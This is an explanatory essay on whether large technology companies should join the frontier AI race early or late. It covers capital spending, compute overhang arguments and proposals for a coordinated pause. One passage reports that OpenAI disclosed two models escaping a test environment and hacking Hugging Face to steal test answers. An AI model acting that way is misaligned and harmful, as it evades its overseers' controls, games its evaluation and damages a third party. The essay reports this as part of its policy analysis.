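# Whether large technology companies should join the AI race early or late

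## What counts as entering the race, and which companies have done so

Since about 2020, a small number of organisations have competed to build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which write text and software, answer questions and increasingly carry out long tasks without supervision. Two of the leaders, OpenAI and Anthropic, began small, with AI as their only business. Most of the others are incumbents, meaning large technology companies that were already rich and established before they took up this work, such as Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Apple. An incumbent can start building early, wait until others have shown what works, or buy what it needs instead of building. Some of the disagreement about which is best arises because people use the words "enter", "early" and "better" loosely.

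A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models itself. An incumbent enters the race when it decides to become a frontier developer. This definition is strict enough that some of the largest spenders on AI have not clearly entered.

### Degrees of entry

A company can take part in frontier AI without training anything, most simply by buying shares in a developer. Amazon began investing in Anthropic in 2023, and in the third quarter of 2025 alone it booked $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on those investments, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

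Supplying computing power is a further step into the race. Developers rent much of theirs from cloud companies, which own the data centres and also sell businesses access to the finished models. Amazon's service for this, Bedrock, offers models from competing developers. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors in October 2026 that six to eight models could be capable of handling at least 95 percent of workloads within two to three years (Millward, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*, 2026). If he is right, the service that sells access to the models may matter more than any single model, though Jassy has a commercial interest in that outcome.

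A company can also license a model, or the technology behind it, and build it into its own products. Apple is the usual example, though not a clear-cut one. In June 2026 it announced a set of general models that it had developed with Google from the technology behind Google's Gemini family, according to *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (Charlton, 2026). The most advanced of them runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud, according to *Apple Will Run Advanced AI Model on Nvidia GPUs via Google Cloud* (Richmond, 2026). Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said that Apple uses none of the Gemini models that Google itself deploys (*New Apple Foundation Models contain 'none' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, MacDailyNews, 2026). Both accounts can be true, since Apple has its own models but did not get them by doing its own frontier training. That makes it a partial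 entrant at most.

Other companies train their own models but aim to stay some months behind the best, because repeating a known result costs less than reaching it first. Microsoft's recent products largely appear to fit this off-frontier strategy. On 17 November 2026 it released seven models and advertised them largely on price. By Microsoft's own figures, its coding model reaches 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for 5% of the price (Microsoft AI, *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance*, 2026). A smaller model for cybersecurity work beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one benchmark, also at a tiny fraction of the cost. But an off-frontier strategy means staying behind deliberately, and Microsoft's executives say they are trying to catch up. It is hard to tell from outside whether a company is behind by choice.

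Full entry means training frontier models, as Google does. In late October 2026, its Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a widely used index of model ability, just after the index had moved 60% of its tests out of public view, as Linford noted in *Gemini 4 Carbon Tops an AI Ranking With 60% Hidden Tests* (2026). Hidden tests are harder to train for, so the result is stronger evidence of ability than a high score on public tests. Google's Gemini app has also reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

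Meta's claim to have entered the race depends more on how the company describes its own models, and no one enforces a definition of "frontier model". In the quarterly results that Meta (2026) published in October, Mark Zuckerberg called the company's Muse Wonder "our first frontier model". In July 2024 he had described an earlier model, Llama 3.1 405B, as frontier-level, a description he now seems to have withdrawn.

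These forms of entry overlap, and a partial entrant may do more to advance frontier AI than a full one. For example, Amazon's money and chips help Anthropic train models that compete to be the best, regardless of how good Amazon's own models are.

### What a frontier model takes

Developers train a model, a program with an enormous quantity of adjustable numbers, on a vast body of text, code and images. The model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right answer more likely. Training a frontier model this way takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Most of these chips come from Nvidia, though Google designs its own. They need data centres with cooling, fast connections and electricity. The largest new sites draw a gigawatt or more, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Even Google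 runs short of capacity. In July 2026 its parent, Alphabet, was supplementing its own with more expensive capacity from other cloud companies, according to S&P Global (2026).

Later stages of training depend less on raw text and more on practice. Developers give the model scored tasks and reinforce whatever behaviour raises the score. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft AI, told the news site Semafor that the next phase is to score messy business work, where success has no clear definition. To do this, a developer wants records of people using its tools, and a product with few users yields little data. Microsoft stopped some of its staff from using Anthropic's Claude Code, partly because of the cost and partly so that they would use Microsoft's Copilot and help to improve it, which annoyed some of them.

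A developer can take a shortcut called distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. Suleyman says that Microsoft refuses to do this. A late starter that doesn't use distillation depends more on researchers who already know how to run a model-training project, and there are not many of them. Suleyman is one example, and he joined Microsoft only in 2024.

### Overhang and lead

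Incumbents hold so much money and so many chips that their inaction matters too, because it can create an overhang. An overhang is money, computing power or known methods that could quickly make AI more capable but are not yet used for that purpose. Apple's cash is an example. Apple returns money to shareholders through buybacks and dividends while its rivals build data centres, as Wheatley described in *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings* (2026). It could redirect some of that money to AI at short notice, although turning it into working data centres would take longer. Methods can also form an overhang. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, but for some years few organisations tried to find out how much it would improve with more chips and data.

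A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. If one company reaches a given level of ability in January and its nearest rival reaches it in May, the lead is four months. Suleyman described Microsoft's position in terms of time when he told Semafor that it was level with what had been "state of the art just a few months ago". Time is a more useful unit than benchmark points because a company can use the time to win customers or test a model for longer before release. Outsiders measure leads from released models, but developers keep newer ones in-house for a while, so the real lead may be longer or shorter than it appears.

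### Who entered, and when

| Company | First steps | Degree of entry | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Alphabet) | Google Brain laboratory, 2011; bought DeepMind, 2014; first Gemini models, December 2023 | Frontier developer; also funds Anthropic and supplies technology to Apple | At the frontier, in competition with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Invested in OpenAI, 2019; first large general model trained in-house, August 2025 | Investor, host and licensee first; now also a developer | Close behind the best, and competing on price |
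| Meta | Research laboratory, 2013; first Llama model, February 2023 | Developer throughout | Claims its first frontier model, Muse Wonder |
| Amazon | Own Titan models and investment in Anthropic, 2023; Nova models, December 2024 | Investor and host; trains its own models behind the best | Sells many developers' models through Bedrock |
| Apple | Apple Intelligence, June 2024; models developed with Google, June 2026 | Licensee, with some training of its own | Partial entrant |
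| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk founded xAI, 2023; SpaceX absorbed it, February 2026 | Frontier developer | Trains the Grok models inside SpaceX |
| Alibaba | First Qwen model, April 2023 | Developer and host; also an investor in the start-up Moonshot AI | Publishes models for anyone to download; the best Chinese models of this kind are some months behind the American leaders |

The incumbent in the xAI row is SpaceX, because xAI was a start-up. SpaceX became a frontier developer through a single transaction instead of years of building. The list includes Alibaba but not DeepSeek, the better-known Chinese developer, because DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and was never a large technology company.

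The dates also show that "early" can mean different things. Microsoft was an early investor but a late developer. Google owned two of the world's strongest AI laboratories by 2014, but in Suleyman's view it did not really pay attention as an organisation until around 2020. Suleyman also notes that OpenAI started only in 2015, and estimates that coding and reasoning models have reached less than 1% of their possible users worldwide. By that measure, a company that starts in 2026 is still early. Suleyman has an obvious interest in thinking so, but a company can be late relative to its rivals and still early relative to the technology, so anyone arguing about timing needs to say which they mean.

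### What the companies are spending

The usual measure of commitment is capital spending, the money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and machines. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the 2026 plans that the four largest spenders gave investors.

| Company | 2026 plan, as of January | 2026 plan, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
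| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

Coverage of the companies' own results supports the October figures. *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results but delivers strong cloud* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that Jassy repeated the $220 billion figure on Amazon's earnings call, compared with $128 billion spent in 2025. Microsoft's figure appears in *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, and Meta's higher floor of $135 billion appears in *Meta's $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts' Average* (EconoTimes, 2026). Alphabet left its range unchanged, so it would have to spend $63–73 billion in the final quarter, up from $51.4 billion in the third, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn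 despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Meta would have to go from about $35 billion to at least $49 billion. These figures are plans, and some of the spending may slip into 2027. Microsoft has already cut $5 billion from its plan because capacity from outside suppliers was late.

The totals are a poor measure of what it costs to enter the race. Amazon's figure includes robots and satellites, and much of what the cloud companies build serves customers, including other AI developers. The biggest spender of the four also relies most on other companies' models. The totals leave out some spending, too. Meta, for example, owns only a fifth of data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will pay to use them through leases that begin in 2028 and 2029.

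Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter, about three quarters of it on short-lived assets, mainly processors. Alphabet spent about 65% of its technical infrastructure budget on servers and networking equipment, which have a useful life of about six years, and the rest on data centres, which last from seven to 40. So an early entrant has to replace most of its hardware before long, while a company that waits can buy newer chips but may lack data centres to put them in.

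The spending now strains even these companies. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more cash than they generated in the third quarter, and Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes. Apple's capital spending in its 2025 financial year was $12.72 billion, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple's AI spending trails far behind other megacaps. It's not hurting sales* (2025). That was about a tenth of what Amazon spent in 2025.

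### Better for whom

Apple also shows that whether a strategy is "better" depends on whom it is meant to benefit. Its restraint on AI pleased shareholders but left iPhone owners with a weaker assistant. Apple's shares trade at about 36 times next year's expected earnings, a premium over the rest of the technology sector. Wheatley quotes an analyst who links that premium to investors' worries about the cost of the AI boom, most of which Apple has avoided. The long-awaited Siri chatbot arrived in the quarter to September 2026, but Wheatley judged it already out of date because rivals offered agents that carry out tasks in several steps.

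Whether early entry is good for a company is a separate question from whether it is good for the rest of the world. A government may want its country's largest companies at the frontier for military or economic reasons, even if their shareholders lose money. The effect on the world's safety depends on whether developers have the time and incentive to test powerful models properly, and on whether one more competitor makes the others hurry. An extra developer that sells good models cheaply could benefit customers while making the world less safe.

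Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX have already entered the race, so the main remaining questions for them are whether they chose the right moment and how much more to spend. Amazon could still decide to put its own models first. Apple has the most left to decide. Before John Ternus took over as chief executive on 1 September 2026, investors expected Apple to spend more on AI, according to MacDailyNews' *New CEO John Ternus likely to shake up Apple's spending strategy* (2026). In November, AppleInsider's *Apple leadership may have differing views on AI strategy* (2026) relayed a report of continuing conflict inside the company over its AI strategy. When analysts asked on Ternus's first earnings call whether Apple planned to sell more AI features, he would not discuss future plans but said that AI gives people a reason to buy a new device.

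## The case for early entry

Suppose Apple will eventually become a frontier developer. If it starts while models are weak, its money improves weak models, and most of the resulting mistakes do little harm. If it waits until models can nearly do serious damage, it spends the same money in a rush and pushes them past that point while researchers are still learning to control the previous generation. On this view, a rich company that stays out of the race is postponing a jump in capability to a more dangerous time.

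The main safety argument for early entry concerns the overhang, in particular how fast a company can still raise its spending. It doesn't require Apple to be an especially careful developer. Amazon could not multiply its 2026 budget by ten. Apple spent about a tenth as much as Amazon in 2025, so it could conceivably raise its spending tenfold, but it could not do so a second time.

Once AI companies have bought all the available chips, physical limits slow further scaling. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that if companies buy those chips this year, they can train much larger models next year. The next increase requires TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most advanced chips, to produce more of them, which takes longer, and the one after that requires new factories, which take longer still. Christiano therefore preferred that training a transformative model cost $10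 billion rather than $1 billion, because developers can still scale up quickly from $1 billion.

### Christiano's arithmetic

Christiano had run a team at OpenAI that trained language models on human ratings of their answers, a technique later used in ChatGPT. By early 2023, some people in AI safety were saying that this work was hastening dangerous AI. Christiano defended it, and *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), from the AI safety start-up Conjecture, attacked his defence. His reply contains the clearest version of the overhang argument. Although he was defending research, his reasoning also applies to the entry of large companies, because both bring AI progress forward.

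Christiano began from the claim that faster progress now tends to mean slower progress later. If something makes AI look a year better today than it otherwise would, dangerous AI arrives less than a year sooner, because progress also depends on investment growing, chips improving, universities and companies training new researchers, and someone building products. Impressive AI speeds all of these up, but they still take time. Christiano thought it plausible that a year gained today would bring the dangerous period forward by only half a year, with slower progress later offsetting the other half.

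His second claim was that a year close to dangerous AI is worth more than a year now. Researchers can study how a system deceives or cheats only once they have one that can, and he expected work on the risks to increase radically as they became more immediate. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can already do. He thought one extra day for policy work in 2023 was worth far more than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

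In a hypothetical timeline without early entry, the world has four more years with weak models and then two years with powerful ones before AI becomes dangerous. Early entry takes one year from the first period and adds half a year to the second, so the danger arrives after five and a half years instead of six. If each year with powerful models is worth two of the earlier ones, the total is 4 + (2 × 2) = 8 without early entry and 3 + (2 × 2.5) = 8 with it. The world breaks even, although it has half a year less to prepare.

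The same calculation works for other numbers. Early entry is worthwhile if the value ratio (how many present years one later year is worth) is greater than the years lost divided by the years regained. The table shows the results in present years, with one year lost in each case.

| Years regained | Danger arrives sooner by | Value ratio needed to break even | Net result if the ratio is 2 | Net result if the ratio is 10 |
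|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 years | 5 | −0.6 | +1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 years | 2 | 0 | +4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 years | 1.25 | +0.6 | +7 |

Christiano guessed that time with very powerful systems is probably worth about twice as much as time in 2023, and in many cases much more. The last column reflects the optimistic end of his views, since he also thought most safety work at the time was at most a tenth as valuable as work done closer to catastrophe.

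Small changes in the repayment matter most when it is low. If it falls from 0.2 years to 0.1, the value ratio needed jumps from 5 to 10, whereas a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 barely changes the ratio. If the repayment is zero, early entry isn't worthwhile at any ratio. For one kind of progress, improvements to the software that lets a model act in steps, Christiano guessed 0.5 but said he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. Early entry is never worthwhile at the bottom of that range and nearly always worthwhile at the top, so the formula is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling the matter.

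### Davidson's wakeup

An overhang is most dangerous if spending on AI rises suddenly. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, included such a rise in a model of AI progress. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), he used the model to estimate how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them.

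Davidson measured progress by the "effective compute" in the largest training run, which is the amount of calculation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It is the quality of the software multiplied by the number of calculations a dollar buys and the number of dollars spent. When he wrote, companies were investing tens of billions of dollars in AI, and he believed that systems short of AGI could add tens of trillions a year to the world economy. He expected investors and companies to notice this difference at some point and "wake up". In his model, this happens when AI could readily automate 6% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that a business could profitably make the switch within a year if it made that a priority.

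After the wakeup, the largest training run takes a rapidly growing share of the world's chips. Davidson guessed that this share would triple each year until it hit a ceiling. He thought in 2023 that the share could still grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and expected that by 2030 it could grow only by a factor of 10 to 100. If the share triples each year, it grows tenfold in about two years.

In a simple version of his model, which leaves out any help from AI itself, effective compute in the largest run grows about fivefold a year while the share is still rising, because chips can be diverted from other uses. Once the share reaches its ceiling, effective compute grows about two and a half times a year, and that growth has to come from better chips, better software and larger total spending.

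The time from 20% to full automation then depends on how much of the required increase in effective compute the diverted chips can supply. Davidson's best guess was that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. If diverted chips supply a factor of ten, the rest takes about eight years at the slower pace. If the total increase needed is only a factor of 100, the same chips cover much more of it and the transition takes two to three years. In his full simulations, which include AI's help with research, the median transition took three years. Transitions of under a year came mostly from cases where the required increase was small and plenty of chips were still available to divert, which is the situation early spenders hope to avoid.

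Davidson was forecasting, though, and did not recommend that anyone spend early. He also simplified by having companies wake up to AI all at once, when in fact they notice at different times. Judging by their spending, most incumbents have already noticed, so their noticing can't cause another jump in spending. Apple's still could, but if Apple matched Amazon's 2026 budget overnight, it would add about 30% to the combined total of the four largest spenders, far short of a tripling. The overhang argument was a good deal stronger for Google or Meta in 2020 than it is for Apple now, unless Apple were to put nearly all of the new money into one training run.

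### OpenAI's version

OpenAI used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify its own speed. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* set out a plan to release successively more powerful systems so that people and governments could adjust to each in turn. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that many at OpenAI thought it would be safest for AGI to arrive early and for far more powerful systems to follow slowly (a slow takeoff), partly because an early start would leave "less of a compute overhang".

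Readers on the forum LessWrong found this puzzling. Under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one pointed out that if AGI arrives soon, companies will not yet have pushed their spending to the limit, so the overhang should be larger. Another replied that Altman was probably thinking of a halt in AGI work. If everyone stopped for ten years while chips kept improving, AGI might then run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop.

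There are two different overhangs, unspent money and unused progress in chips. The first is greatest if AGI comes early, and the second is greatest if AI research stops while chip-making continues. OpenAI's argument makes sense for chips, but the case for incumbents entering early is mostly about money. A leading developer that simply hurries could reach dangerous models while Apple's cash is still unspent.

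*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* defends OpenAI's position more fully, though its two writers did not work at OpenAI and were not entirely convinced. They conceded that a slow takeoff after a long wait would be even better, but argued that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon, because in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western and most openly worried about the risks. Such a group might agree to slow down when it mattered. But this argument conflicts with the case for more incumbents, since every company that joins is another that has to agree. An incumbent's early entry would use up some overhang but also make a later agreement harder.

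One reader of that essay arrived at Christiano's figure of one half by considering a pause in development. Suppose that better algorithms and better chips contribute equally to progress, and that developers stop work for six months. Chips keep improving during the pause, so three months' worth of progress accumulates and arrives quickly when work resumes. The pause gains six months now and loses three later, which is the reverse of Christiano's trade.

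In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander tried to supply the reasoning that OpenAI had left out. He imagined one AI with an IQ of 200 and another with an IQ of 1,000. People could probably cope with the first and learn from it, so they should want as long as possible before the second. If researchers have already found the easy improvements, the only way to get from the first to the second is to add computing power, which is slow to build and hard to hide. If they haven't, the first AI might find those improvements itself and reach the second level before anyone notices.

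Alexander also described an argument about leads. A careful developer that is two years ahead can slow down for two years without falling behind, and should wait to do so until models become dangerous. An incumbent could use this as a reason to enter early and get in front. But this argument relies much more on a company's restraint than Christiano's does. In Christiano's argument, progress slows when the spare money and chips run out, whether or not anybody is being responsible. A lead helps only if the company gives it up when it is worth the most money, and Alexander doubted that companies would. He also doubted that they could keep a lead long enough to use it this way.

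He also did not think OpenAI was following its own advice. A company that wanted society to adjust would release one system and wait until people had adapted to it before releasing another. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February 2023 and was planning to release GPT-4 a few months later.

### Money runs out, but chips and skills remain

Altman later began raising money for new chip factories. A commenter under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* asked why someone worried about a compute overhang would want to make more chips, and suspected that the argument had come after the decision. That may be true of Altman, but the question also raises a problem for people who make the argument sincerely. Besides spending idle money, an incumbent that enters early orders chips years ahead, which gives manufacturers a reason to expand, and it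 hires people and teaches them to train large models. Those factories and skills will still be there when models become dangerous.

Christiano's reasoning already includes this objection, which he thought partly right. If every cause of progress moved forward by one day, dangerous AI would come one day sooner, with no time recovered later. So the time recovered must average zero across all kinds of progress. If advancing some kinds recovers time, advancing others must lose more time than it first appears to. He expected advances in neglected areas to recover time, because money would otherwise flood into those areas later, and thought this was probably true of software and AI-specific investment. For more and better chips, he put the time recovered well below zero.

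An incumbent's entry can both use up existing computing capacity and add to it. If the company buys chips that would otherwise have gone to another AI company, it adds little to the world's supply. If it diverts existing chips from video recommendations, for example, to training, it uses up an overhang, as the argument requires. But if it pays for factories that nobody would otherwise have built for years, it adds to the stock available later. The spending plans for 2026 include a great deal of new construction, so they fit the argument less well than the phrase "spending idle cash" suggests. Servers wear out, though trained researchers generally remain available for longer.

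Another objection is that an incumbent that spends its savings this year will earn more money next year, so early entry doesn't permanently use up its funds. Defenders of early entry answer that the danger lies in a sudden increase in spending, and a company that already spends most of what it earns has little room for one.

Conjecture objected, more basically, that using up an overhang is the same thing as making AI more capable. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture said that for a few years this trick was little known outside a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon, which slowed progress. Once it became public, developers trained their models to do it, and the models improved significantly. Christiano disputed this history. He said several people found the trick independently within two months of GPT-3's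 release in 2020, and it failed to spread because few people had access to the model and the trick did not yet work very well.

Conjecture also argued that small gains compound, and drew a curve of exponential progress on which a slight early push leads to catastrophe significantly sooner. The curve is a little misleading. If capability grows by a steady percentage each year and early entry moves the whole curve forward by one year, the gap in capability between the old and new curves keeps widening, but the gap in time stays at exactly one year. Steady compounding therefore means that none of the lost time is recovered, which is enough to defeat the case for early entry, but it does not make the original loss any larger. The loss would grow only if early entry also raised the growth rate, for instance by drawing in investors who would otherwise have stayed away. Time would be recovered only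 if something such as the supply of chips kept roughly to its old schedule and held everyone up.

### Whether it would have happened anyway

The argument assumes that the later rush of spending is coming. Christiano's critics replied that he was treating the present way of building AI as inevitable. In their view, the field did not have to settle on single, very large, general models trained on text. It might have continued with systems built from explicit rules and symbols, or with small models that each handle part of a problem. GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to what scale could do, and without them the field could have developed differently, possibly more safely. If so, the people who pushed large models early helped determine what kind of AI was built, as well as how soon.

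Christiano gave more weight to underlying causes, such as cheaper computing and obvious commercial demand, and less to particular discoveries. There is also some disagreement about whether the present path is a bad one. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* quotes Jan Leike, who took over Christiano's old team at OpenAI. Leike recalled that a few years earlier, the likely route to AGI had been to train agents from scratch to win games. Those agents would have learned very little about what people value, whereas language models learn a lot about it from their training text. Even the critics agreed that a pure version of the game-playing route would have been worse.

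By 2026, the choice of path has mostly been made, because the industry Apple would be joining has already settled on large models. It is also uncertain whether Apple would ever become a frontier developer without entering early. If it wouldn't, there would be no later rush for early entry to prevent. Suppose there is an even chance that Apple would never have entered, and that early entry would otherwise regain half a year for each year lost. On average, early entry then regains only a quarter of a year, so to break even, each year regained must be worth four times as much as each year lost, instead of twice. So far, Apple has not fit well with the prediction that the incumbents will all join eventually.

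Another worry is that the speed of takeoff may not depend on spending at all. A reader of *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, since the technology mostly determines the speed, and offered rough odds. In a world where takeoff is fast regardless and AI is very hard to control, humanity's chance of survival might be 1% without acceleration and zero with it. In a world where overhangs matter and control is merely tricky, acceleration might raise the chance from 5% to 50%. If the two worlds are equally likely, the average chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without. Nearly all of that advantage comes from the 50% figure, which is a guess. If acceleration raised the chance only from 5% to 6%, the two averages would be equal.

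### Where Christiano himself came down

Christiano thought faster AI progress had been good for the world until about the time of GPT-3 and had probably been harmful since, and he did not conclude that developers should speed up. If somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, he wrote, the world would probably have been better off, because developers would have found the easy improvements sooner and everyone would have had longer to respond. By 2023 society was already putting much more effort into understanding AI, and developers were already on course to scale up enormously. He thought the overhang argument made faster progress less harmful than other people supposed, but did not make it good. He said he might well change his mind if safety work in 2023 turned out to have achieved very little compared with later work.

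Alexander found that safety researchers were already leaning against acceleration. Those he spoke to had enough work with existing models and would have preferred to understand them properly before the next generation came out. One told him that the case for acceleration had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost nothing worth experimenting on.

Both views suggest that the argument weakens over time. It is strongest when researchers could have learned little in the year given up, as was arguably true in 2015. Models now carry out long tasks without supervision, and researchers have plenty to study, so a year lost in 2026 may be worth nearly as much as a year gained later. If a later year is worth only a quarter more than a present one, early entry has to gain 0.8 of a later year for each present year lost to break even.

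## The case for late entry or none

Christiano's arithmetic includes years but not companies. An incumbent that becomes a frontier developer brings shareholders and a lobbying budget as well as money, and it then stands to lose if governments or rivals decide to slow AI down. This is the main worry of people who would rather incumbents entered late or stayed out.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised the point with Christiano in a 2023 argument about how many weeks sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT. Apart from the lost time, Habryka worried most about how many companies ChatGPT had drawn into AI. He thought regulation would probably be much harder to get started if Microsoft and Google both committed to AI. He also thought the two companies were much less careful than the specialist laboratories' leaders at the time, and called them "moral-maze like institutions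 with tons of momentum". The phrase comes from *Moral Mazes*, the sociologist Robert Jackall's book about corporations where managers get ahead by pleasing their superiors and nobody is clearly accountable for the result. Habryka added that he was not really endorsing the laboratories.

Zach Stein-Perlman, then a researcher at the forecasting group AI Impacts, described the general problem the same year. He called a world more "multipolar" if it has more developers near the frontier and shorter leads between them, and he warned anyone trying to slow AI not to bring that about. More developers make a joint slowdown harder to arrange. Shorter leads leave less time for what he called the alignment tax, the extra time and money it takes to make a model safe. A company that is four months ahead can test a model for three months and still release it first, but if an incumbent arrives one month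 behind, the company would come second if it tested for that long. And if any one developer could cause a catastrophe alone, every newcomer adds decisions that somebody can get wrong, though Stein-Perlman found this framing less convincing than the rest.

### One more company that has to agree

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, because it thought AI might soon build its own successors without much human oversight. It was the first frontier developer to make such a call, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require "multiple well-resourced labs at or near the frontier, in multiple countries" to agree, as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI*. Without that agreement,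 less cautious developers could use the pause to catch up, according to heise online's summary of the proposal in *Skynet scenario*.

In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to their test. A week later more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI if that became necessary. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that those he had spoken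 to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause now (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

By September, people at the AI companies were using stronger language. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved the problem of controlling its models well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. On 12 September, Amodei, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

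*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Amodei's suggestion, made on 30 November, that Congress consider a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to help develop the next one. If such a rule bound Anthropic but not a rival four months behind, even the shorter pause would delay Anthropic by two months per generation of models, and its lead would be gone after two generations. If the rule bound both companies, the lead would stay at four months. The rule therefore has to cover every developer close enough to benefit from another's delay, and an incumbent that enters the race becomes one more company to cover.

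If the agreement is voluntary, each of those companies can also wreck it. If each developer is 90% likely to keep its word, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three developers and 48% with seven. This calculation assumes that the companies decide independently, which they don't. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts that Musk, who had not joined the AI industry's earlier joint calls for a slowdown, backed Amodei's call an hour after it appeared. *The Pacing of the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher who denied that the laboratories were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain by holding back together but each does better by going ahead, whatever the others do. Irving argued that the danger had become great enough to give a company its own reason to stop, and that each one that stops makes it easier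 for the next. If he is right, the number of companies matters less than which one stops first.

Companies have slowed down on their own, but only a little. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic reported a six-week delay in starting to train its next model. A company more than six weeks ahead could take such a delay and keep its lead. Longer delays would need agreement among companies. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that companies are more likely to cooperate on safety when they trust one another, when they share the gains from cooperating and the losses from failing to, and when a company loses little by holding back alone and gains little by pressing ahead while others hold back.

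Apple's entry would weaken at least two of these conditions. The existing developers have spent years learning how the others behave but have no such experience with Apple, and any of them that held back alone could lose customers to one more rival. The shared losses would not change much, since a catastrophe would hurt Apple whether or not it trained models.

Rivals who agree to delay their products may also be breaking competition law. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, proposed an industry body that would have narrow exemptions from that law and could enforce coordinated delays among "the handful of key actors". His plan depends on there being only a handful. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators an office and a badge inside each frontier company depends on this too, to some extent, because each new developer needs its own team of evaluators and few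 people have the skills.

Some people who want a slowdown would still like more developers. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit group known for its forecast *AI 2027*, wants the United States and China to verify each other's restraint while several companies in several countries scale up slowly, according to Axios' *First look*. It hopes to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. The group also worries about a few companies or countries holding too much power, a risk that is greater with fewer developers. Its plan is compatible with Stein-Perlman's warning if new developers join only after inspectors can check what everyone is doing, because any that join earlier add to the number of companies that must be persuaded.

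### What incumbents have lobbied for

Habryka's prediction about regulation is more than three years old, and events in 2025 supported it. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the US Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. With no federal law to replace state laws, the ban would have left AI with very few rules. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1. Meta then set up a political fund to support state candidates friendly to the AI industry. It also refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code for general AI models, although Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed.

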